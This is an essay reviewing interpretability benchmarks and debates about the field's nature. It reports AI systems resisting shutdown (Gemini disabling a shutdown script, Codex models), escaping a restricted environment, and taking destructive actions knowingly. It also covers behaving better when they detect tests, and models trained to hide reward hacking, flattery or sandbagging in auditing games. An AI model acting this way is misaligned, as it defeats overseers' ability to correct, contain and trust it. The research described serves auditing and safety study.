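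Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. They took posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as baseball, and searched for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. They also favoured latents with a measurable effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Most of the gap with prompting disappeared when they considered only how well the answers included the concept.

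This is good evidence that some SAE latents steer much better than the average in AxBench suggests, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics for which they had found a suitable latent, whereas Wu and colleagues gave every method the same list. The LoRA score also came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, not from the new topics. Prompting did better on the new topics too, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each latent, which they describe as a change from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues report doing the same for each concept, so the tuning probably doesn't explain the improvement.

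Even Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend steering with latents for products. They call it a form of controlled damage to the model and see its main use in research, where it can confirm what a latent does.

### Finding circuits and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. The tasks include naming the indirect object, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

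In the circuit track, each method ranks the model's connections by importance. The researchers then keep the highest-ranked ones, replace the signals in all the others with their values on a different input, and measure

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference between two answers and "nothing" means that no connection is left intact. If the full model has a difference of 3, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 2.4, then $f$ is 0.8 and the circuit falls 0.2 short of the model. One of the benchmark's two scores averages this distance over circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so nobody has to choose a cut-off.

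| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, averaged over several gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Patching every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow to run |
| Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

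These are distances on the indirect-object task, so lower is better. The random scores follow almost directly from how the benchmark samples circuit sizes. The largest circuit contains all of the connections, and the second largest contains half. If a circuit recovers nothing until every connection is present, the distance is 1 up to the halfway point and then falls in a straight line to 0, which gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The same calculation shows that half of the possible range comes from circuits with more than half of the connections, which are not small.

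Attribution patching only estimates what exact patching measures, so its success on Qwen is surprising. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Both methods also test each connection by itself, which poorly predicts the effect of removing many at once, for example when a model has backup heads.

The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit. Here the score is the AUROC for distinguishing the circuit's connections from the rest, so higher is better. A version of attribution patching that averages gradients scored 0.81, while exact patching scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking (0.44). This is only one network, but the result is a reason not to assume that the measurement that takes more compute is the correct one.

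In the second track, a method has to find where the model stores a particular variable, such as which of four answers is correct. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy, averaged over layers. This is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the answer that a simple program predicts.

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | Country of a city, Llama 3.1 8B | Carrying the 1, Llama 3.1 8B |
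|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the vector | 63 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole vector | 44 | 47 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search learns its directions from labelled examples by maximising the same kind of score that the benchmark reports, so one would expect it to score highest. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a target for methods that find features without labels. The poor results of SAEs are more informative, because the researchers used the same labelled examples to select SAE latents and entries of the residual stream. Those entries have no special status, yet selecting among them generally worked at least as well as selecting among latents. This doesn't mean individual entries have clear meanings, since a selection can include many of them.

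No method did well at finding a variable for carrying the 1 in addition. The results for Gemma were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have such a variable. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a model can add without one. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't have the variable.

The organisers of a workshop later invited other teams to improve on these results, and three teams entered the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the rankings from four methods and got the best result on GPT-2 small by the benchmark's other score, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits usually behaved much like the full model, but on multiple-choice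 questions in Llama their distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for attribution patching with one gradient. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is best on both scores.

Only one team entered the variable track. It added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search, which raised the score for locating a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70% but didn't improve the score for carrying the 1. Arad and colleagues are cautious about the gain because Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough non-linear map can appear to find a variable that the model doesn't have. The simpler of the team's two methods did better on the country task, which is somewhat reassuring, but the team would still need to run the same search on a random network.

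### Can the benchmarks tell one SAE from another?

SAE designs have changed since Wu and colleagues ran their tests, so a better design might close the gap. To find out, researchers need a reliable way to rank SAEs. They usually use *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests only for SAEs. It measures, for example, how well a few latents predict a label, how accurately a language model can describe latents, and whether removing certain latents corrects a biased classifier.

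Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these tests. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Some scores barely changed, but scores for targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing latents tied to one category harms only that category's classifier, varied more in one setting. The average score there was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for a single comparison to be reliable.

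Chanin then tested SAEs repeatedly during training. At some settings, scores for targeted probe perturbation and the bias-correction test fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The bias-correction test also failed on artificial data with known features, where at some settings SAEs that recovered the features better scored lower. Chanin advises against using either test.

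The most reliable test was a version of probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' (2025) comparison of SAEs with supervised baselines. It uses 113 datasets instead of the original test's five. Even this version did not reliably distinguish four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, a design in which smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds. On nine of the measures, a different variant won with each seed, so someone who trained each variant only once would have chosen a winner largely by chance.

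This is a serious problem for anyone claiming a small improvement in SAE design. It matters much less for the comparison between SAEs and probes in AxBench, where the gap was about 0.25 when the researchers used the published labels.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a stricter test in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial activations built from known features. Probes on SAE latents do poorly there too, even though every feature in the data was built as a direction, so their poor results on language models are not by themselves evidence that the models' features are non-linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the features themselves, so a low reconstruction error can be misleading.

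### Uncovering a behaviour nobody has described

Safety researchers often don't know which concept to look for, and auditing games imitate this situation. One group trains a model to behave badly in a particular way, and another group tries to discover the behaviour without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 in which four teams with different access investigated a model trained to pursue high scores from a flawed reward system and to hide that objective. Three teams found the objective. Such a game shows that auditing can work, but it needs expert players, who can't replay it once they know the answer.

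Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the players with an AI agent. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

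| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the model continues raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
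| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs and collects the results. Without it, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from using them thoroughly.

Tools that read or change activations helped in some cases. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The most useful were activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prompts that elicit confessions. SAEs and the logit lens added little for any type of model. On models with the stronger training against confession, the five tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points.

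SAEs clearly helped in one case that is not visible in the averages. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With one of these models, the agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 runs) and with text completion and a helper (15 runs).

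Good results for a tool on its own didn't reliably carry over to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes:

- The agent often neglected its tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never used it.
- Misleading output drew it away from better questions. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them.
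- It failed to turn evidence into the right guess. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features for the format of competition problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

The ranking of tools could change with a more capable agent or a human expert, because either might make better use of the same evidence. It also depends on how the researchers built the models. Text completion with a helper found more than 80% of the behaviours implanted with documents, perhaps because those models were trained to produce that kind of text. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box methods were not enough to identify models that deliberately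 underperformed.

### A mixture of tools in a system card

Developers can use several tools together. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a long safety report on the model, covers several kinds of internal analysis. Anthropic examined whether the model recognised that it was being tested, since a model that does might behave better than usual. It measured recognition that the model had not put into words and inhibited the internal representations associated with it. It also searched records of the model's training for similar signs that the model was aware of being graded but didn't say so. The card also reports results from probes for emotions.

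*Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, analysis of the model's activations indicated that it was privately considering that it might be in a test. In an automated audit, the model also mentioned being tested about 30% more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed that rise mostly to more refusals and changes in how the model phrased them, rather than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. Changes in what a model writes about tests can therefore be misleading, so it is useful to examine its activations as well.

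*White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, explains that Anthropic also trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find which features affected the output. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how an earlier version of the model escaped a restricted environment and then publicised how it had done so. Features related to concealment could suggest what to investigate in a case like this, although a feature's label alone doesn't establish a motive.

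Unlike AuditBench, these analyses had no planted answer to check against. Nobody knows in which transcripts the model suspected a test, so the error rate of the 29% figure is unknown. Inhibiting the representations gives more convincing evidence, because it can show whether recognising a test changes what the model does, as the J-lens experiment on blackmail did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still showed significant awareness of tests and of being graded, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of this awareness. It also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal states indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

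### The best results side by side

| Task | Strongest interpretability tool | Strongest simple baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept | Difference of means, 0.942 | Prompting a language model, 0.929 | Wu and colleagues |
| Steer towards a known concept | ReFT-r1, 0.543 | Prompting, 0.894 | Wu and colleagues |
| Find a circuit (names task, Qwen; lower is better) | Attribution patching with averaged gradients, 0.01–0.02 | Attribution patching with one gradient, 0.15 | Mueller and colleagues |
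| Locate a known variable (a city's country, Llama) | Distributed alignment search, 58%, or 70% with a non-linear step | Selected entries of the vector, 53% | Mueller and colleagues; Arad and colleagues |
| Uncover a hidden behaviour | Activation oracles and confession-based steering, on some models only | Text completion with a helper, 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |

In the first four rows, the researchers named the concept, task or variable in advance, which a probe requires but an SAE doesn't. Those results don't show whether SAEs are worth using to discover concepts that nobody thought to label. The last row is a closer test, but researchers had deliberately trained the hidden behaviours into the model, which may make them easier to find than problems that emerge by accident. The two tools can also be combined. Someone could use an SAE to suggest an unexpected concept, collect labelled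 examples of it, and then train a probe to detect it.

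## Is interpretability one discipline or a toolkit?

Interpretability researchers took most of their methods from other fields, and no single method does best on every task. One could conclude that interpretability is just a toolkit, a collection of methods that people use for different purposes. There is no official test for a discipline, but established ones usually have a shared object of study, shared assumptions about it, shared standards of evidence, results that build on one another, and common places to train and publish. Interpretability meets these conditions unevenly:

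| Condition | How well interpretability meets it |
|---|---|
| Shared object | Well. Researchers study trained neural networks, mostly transformers. |
| Shared assumptions | Partly. Many assume that features are sparse directions, but they disagree about the basic unit of explanation. |
| Shared standards of evidence | Weakly. There are several proposals, and researchers choose among them. |
| Cumulative results | Partly. Work on induction heads has built up over years, but researchers have also reinvented older methods. |
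| Common venues and training | Increasingly. Two separate communities now share some workshops and benchmarks. |

The field's weakest point is its standards of evidence. Bereska and Gavves called for agreed standards in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still described the field's standards as evolving.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that even the field's name is used with four different meanings. The last two columns of this table apply those meanings to Hewitt and Liang's probing of ELMo and to Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias in GPT-2.

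| Meaning | What it covers | ELMo study | GPT-2 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research from the community that formed around the term | No | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

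Vig and colleagues intervened on neurons and attention heads, so their study is mechanistic even in the strictest technical sense. But it isn't mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense, because they came from an older community that studied language models within natural language processing (NLP). One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, helped found that community's main workshop.

Neel Nanda's 2022 guide defined the field by culture and "research taste" rather than strict technical criteria. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, a model-editing method that uses patching. He also credited patching to the 2022 paper on ROME, although Vig and colleagues had used it two years earlier.

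Who belongs to the field depends on which of the four meanings is used, but under all four the field studies trained networks. The confusion over the name is therefore weak evidence that interpretability lacks a subject of its own.

### Two communities, one set of methods

The cultural meanings exist because two groups worked separately. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own conference track. The mechanistic community began with Chris Olah's work on image models, where its approach was new. When Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had already been studying the subject for five years.

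Many of those who joined them came from outside NLP, or even from outside machine learning. They often believed that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publication because it might help developers build more dangerous models. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community was growing. Its newcomers often knew little about NLP, because the reading lists in popular tutorials started with papers from 2021 or 2022.

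Both groups therefore did some of the same work. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAEs only in 2025, after other researchers had spent two years interpreting SAE latents. In 2023, Belinkov complained that one paper on reading and controlling models' representations had ignored about five years of related research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that the field reinvents probing every year.

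This counts against interpretability as a cumulative science, because researchers can't build on work they haven't read. But it also suggests that the two groups were studying the same thing. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe mechanistic work on language models as a direct continuation of the NLP research. They also found that both communities had the same arguments, such as those about correlation and causation and about how powerful a probe should be. People studying unrelated subjects probably wouldn't keep arriving at the same methods and objections. The history looks more like one discipline whose members communicated poorly than two separate groups using the same tools.

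Earlier studies had described individual attention heads, but the mechanistic researchers' work on induction heads explained how two heads work together. Mechanistic and NLP researchers still have different interests, and NLP researchers make more use of linguistics and automata theory.

The two traditions have since moved closer together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" partly because students want to work on the subject and charities linked to effective altruism have given millions for it. In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, covers both traditions. Training remains less unified, with some people entering through a doctorate in NLP and others through MATS, a mentoring programme in AI safety. Since 2021, MATS has become a main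 route for those without a background in machine learning.

### Is there one right way to take a network apart?

Interpretability researchers have no agreed unit of explanation. Depending on the method, the unit may be a neuron, a direction, a small subspace, an attention head or a piece of a weight matrix. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use even the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. The distinction helps to separate the question of whether a model represents facts about its user from the question of whether it stores them in single neurons or in directions spread over many.

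Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. The number of SAE latents for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. Researchers often treat this feature splitting as a defect, but it is one only if the concept has a true number of features. Biologists don't need that kind of assumption. One may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description is the only real one.

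Williams and colleagues therefore recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that a science often needs several models of the same system, each dividing it up differently for a different purpose. On this view, a decomposition is good if it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene. The best decomposition for detecting deception may not be the best for explaining how a neural network generalises.

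This answer works well for feature splitting, because a dictionary with one latent for base64 text and a dictionary with three can both be right, just as "bird" and "sparrow" can both describe the same animal. It works poorly for absorption, because if a latent that supposedly detects words beginning with S misses "short", its description is wrong at any level of detail. Williams and colleagues accept that some obstacles are real and empirical, and think that stating assumptions openly makes it easier to distinguish these obstacles from problems created by an explanatory scheme.

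### Does borrowing make a field a toolkit?

Pluralism alone doesn't make interpretability a toolkit, since biologists are pluralists too. Neuroscience is an even closer comparison because it also borrows its tools. Neuroscientists record from cells with electronics, scan brains using magnetic resonance, which physicists discovered, and control neurons with light-sensitive proteins from microbes. Neuroscience is still generally considered a discipline, so borrowing tools isn't enough to make interpretability a mere toolkit.

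In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver described neuroscience as having a "mosaic unity". Its branches fit together because each contributes findings that limit the possible explanations of a mechanism, not because they all reduce to one basic theory. In one of his main examples, memory for places, psychologists study how an animal finds its way, physiologists study the hippocampus and the strengthening of its synapses, and molecular biologists study the receptors that trigger the strengthening. If the proposed receptors could not produce the changes that physiologists observe, at least one of these accounts would have to change.

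By this standard, the question is whether findings from one borrowed tool limit what researchers can conclude with another, and for induction heads they do. In small models, the weights, ablation experiments and Hoogland and colleagues' measure of complexity during training all support the same account of these heads. If the heads had formed long after the model learned to continue repeated text, researchers would have had to revise their account of what the heads do.

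Elsewhere, results from different methods don't yet fit together. Neuron descriptions, transcoder features and the components found by parameter decomposition all describe the same feed-forward layers. Comparisons have mostly measured which method reproduces more of a model's performance with fewer parts, and we learn little from them about whether another method would find the same mechanism. Interpretability therefore has mosaic unity for a few well-studied mechanisms, but for much of its subject it is still closer to a toolkit.

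### A definition based on explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must meet four conditions:

| Condition | What the explanation must do | What the condition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Explain the network itself, including why it gives each possible next token its probability | An account of a whole product with its prompts and tools, such as one based on reading a chatbot's written reasoning |
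| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist in the network | A useful fiction that helps people to predict the output |
| Causal-mechanistic | Follow the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps | A correlation, a general law or a purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood" |
| Falsifiable | Make claims that an experiment could refute | A claim that fits every possible result |

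Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition meets all four criteria. It concerns only the network, refers to angles that the activations encode, and follows the calculation from the embedding to the answer. It would have been refuted if removing the frequencies they identified had not affected the network's output.

Much other work in the field doesn't meet this definition. A probe finds only a correlation. Influence functions connect a behaviour to training data without following the computation between input and output. Even attribution graphs have gaps, because they contain error terms and hold attention patterns fixed. The definition therefore describes an ideal better than it does current practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the focus on models rather than whole systems is partly a historical accident. This focus becomes a serious limit when a product combines several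 models, since they may behave together in ways that analysing each one doesn't explain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a common standard of success. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations at each layer. For a network that adds with the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. How close the match must be depends on the use. They expect someone who wants guarantees about a critical system to need more precision than someone who wants to steer a model, and they accept that how to measure precision also depends on people's goals.

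The best support for the discipline view in their paper may be the definition of a representation, which they adapt from Harding (2023). Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information, and if an intervention can make the network misrepresent the property. For the sentiment of a film review:

- a probe can read the sentiment from the activations;
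- erasing the sentiment makes the model worse at judging reviews;
- copying activations from a positive review into a run on a negative one makes the model more likely to treat the negative review as positive.

Probes come from statistics, erasure from linear algebra and patching from causal inference, but here researchers use each to test part of a single claim, as one would expect in a discipline.

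Causal abstraction offers a common language for such claims. Whatever unit researchers prefer, they can name a variable in a program, say where the network stores it and predict what swapping its value will do. Williams and colleagues see it as compatible with pluralism, because it lets high-level and low-level descriptions of one network serve different purposes. Its use is still limited. Saphra and Wiegreffe found in 2024 that mechanistic research rarely referred to causality, even though most definitions of the field implied it.

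Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the whole project of mechanistic interpretability depends on the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise to new data. The conjecture doesn't cover answers that a network has memorised. The modular-addition network and induction heads are encouraging examples, but the clearest evidence comes from small models on simple tasks. A discipline can depend on an unproven conjecture if its members share it, but some interpretability researchers now plan their work so that it doesn't need this one.

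### A physics to go with the biology

Simon and colleagues propose that interpretability should become the biology of deep learning, alongside a new theory called "learning mechanics" that would be its physics. The theory would use a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule, all of which researchers can specify or inspect, to make quantitative predictions about training and its results. One early success is a rule for adjusting settings such as the learning rate to a network's width. With this rule, developers can tune the settings on a small model and transfer them to a much wider one, where they remain close to optimal.

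A theory of this kind wouldn't reveal what a particular direction means. Interpretability researchers can investigate that, but Simon and colleagues consider this research largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They think a theory of learning could put it on firmer foundations by making four common assumptions precise and testing them. These are linearity, sparsity, locality (features and circuits belong to particular parts of the network) and compositionality (complex computations are made up of simpler ones).

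Researchers know that these assumptions don't always hold. Circular features for the days of the week violate the strong form of linearity, and backup heads complicate locality. A good theory would predict from the data and the training process when each assumption fails. It might explain, for example, why a model links countries to their capitals with a linear map but not companies to their chief executives. Interpretability researchers would find such cases, and theorists would try to explain them.

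If this worked, interpretability would gain the shared theory it now lacks. But the theory Simon and colleagues argue for is still incomplete. Much of their evidence concerns simplified networks or broad measurements such as the loss, which is far from predicting a circuit in a language model.

### Six research programmes

Researchers who use the same tools may also have different goals. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six "orientations", which are research programmes with their own goals, assumptions and trade-offs. Pragmatic interpretability aims to make useful progress on safety with whatever method works. Ambitious interpretability aims to explain completely how a model computes. Developmental interpretability studies how models change as they learn. The other three orientations are looking for the causes of behaviour across time, asking models to interpret themselves, and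 automating the search for mechanisms.

Barez and colleagues distinguish orientations from methods, since researchers with different orientations may use the same method. They don't rank the six orientations, because the best choice depends on the goal, the available resources and how much uncertainty is acceptable. The boundaries between orientations aren't sharp. For example, training a sparse network to make it easier to read is a practical design change that serves an ambitious goal, and they suggest it may be a separate "engineering" orientation.

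Researchers with different goals can share a discipline, as chemists do when some develop drugs and others study how bonds form. But pragmatic and ambitious interpretability researchers also disagree about whether the field should keep the aim that gave it its name.

### The pragmatic case

Nanda once hoped for a near-complete understanding of networks. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of that hope is probably dead. His team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

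The team had been disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, including its own. SAEs left large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair made interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools, which made their behaviour harder to explain. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, explanatory optimism may hold for only part of what a network does.

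The team also thinks that researchers easily fool themselves about progress. It spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents. It partly succeeded, but couldn't say what a somewhat smaller error would let anyone do. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it expected probes built on SAE latents to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

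They now begin with a long-term goal that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if these fail.

The main example from Google DeepMind's team is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to know how the model recognised tests, and SAEs did no better. The vector could also have contained concepts that cause bad behaviour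 directly, which the DeepMind team doubts but considers important to check.

Some of the team's own work doesn't examine the model's internals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

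The team accepts that much of this isn't mechanistic interpretability, which it defines as using a model's internals to understand its behaviour. Its scope now also includes using internals for other purposes, such as monitoring, and understanding models without looking inside them. The team doesn't much mind what people call this broader work. It thinks interpretability researchers' skills, such as working with activations and testing hypotheses about puzzling behaviour, are useful on many problems. This is close to an explicit defence of the toolkit view.

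### The ambitious case

Leo Gao (2025) defended the older aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows at once how many assumptions were wrong. He expects this advantage to matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they may when a model is hiding its aims.

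He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, whereas a fix found by trial and error may fail without warning. The Gemini case gives this argument some support. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's team couldn't examine those models, so its simple explanation covers only Gemini.

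Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks useful feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its description, or test a circuit with causal scrubbing, and measure how much the model's performance drops. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker tests for now and measure progress by whether their methods pass stronger ones. The zero scores confirm that complete understanding is still far away.

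As evidence that the field is advancing, Gao compares the circuit for naming the indirect object in GPT-2 small with his team's circuits in weight-sparse models. The sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks he considers roughly as complex, whereas every head in the older circuit has 64 channels. The comparison is uneven because his team trained its models to be simple, while GPT-2 already existed. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the approach will extend to existing models. He hopes researchers will first produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, and then apply what they learn to GPT-2.

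### Replies to both sides

Google DeepMind's team thinks researchers already do too much undirected research because they enjoy it. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have been hampered by having to choose work that paid off within ten years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much the field needs. It recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is leading anywhere, but allows researchers to continue if they have a reason.

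A later critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that practical scores will crowd out understanding. Interpretability tools take extra effort, but reviewers compare them with simple methods that don't look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever beats those methods, even if it explains little. The team has a partial answer, because a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, it might require researchers to discover a model's hidden goal, or to predict the smallest prompt change that will stop the model from deceiving its user. Methods that don't use a model's internals may still win on such tasks, as they did on average in AuditBench.

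In reply to Gao, one reader asks what "full understanding" could mean. A large model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. Perhaps a person could study only the part relevant to each question, but to be certain of the answer, they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that might change it. If a strong but uncertain argument is enough, the reader sees little reason to call the approach ambitious rather than pragmatic. The reader still supports most of the research, partly because it may be more likely to apply to very different systems.

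Another reader defended ambitious work by arguing that pragmatic methods have limits. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, they may teach it to hide deception from the probe. Researchers who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly, and their signal might be harder to evade. This seems the best argument for deeper understanding, because greater skill with simple tools wouldn't remove the problem, but it depends on researchers gaining that understanding in time.

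The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Google DeepMind's team wants reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several, and Gao agrees that research needs empirical feedback. They mainly disagree about whether detailed knowledge of today's models will carry over to later ones. So far, induction heads and steering along directions have carried over from small models to larger ones, but the list of 26 heads in GPT-2 small has not. General principles have therefore carried over better than detailed maps, and a complete account of one model would contain a lot of that detail.

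### Training, funding and peer review

On the pragmatic view, students should learn a wide range of simple methods and how to design a fair comparison. Google DeepMind's team advises spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate. Students who want to do ambitious research need longer training in mathematics and close study of small models, where they can hope to check every step. If interpretability is a discipline, both groups also need to learn its history, including the NLP research that many tutorials left out.

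Funders who take the pragmatic view can fund work on a specific problem and judge the results fairly soon. Ambitious projects need years of support, often without a useful product, and computing power to train special models. It's hard to tell how the field now divides its effort. Wiblin reports that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. That would make pragmatic work a minority of the field, but the review's categories are loose enough that it lists the philosopher David Chalmers under pragmatic interpretability.

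A pragmatic peer reviewer would ask whether a simpler method does the job as well, and shouldn't mind if the best method is old, while an ambitious reviewer would ask how much of the computation the explanation leaves out. Gao sees a problem with incentives, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than one that passed a weaker test years ago. He wants the field to give researchers more credit for rigour.

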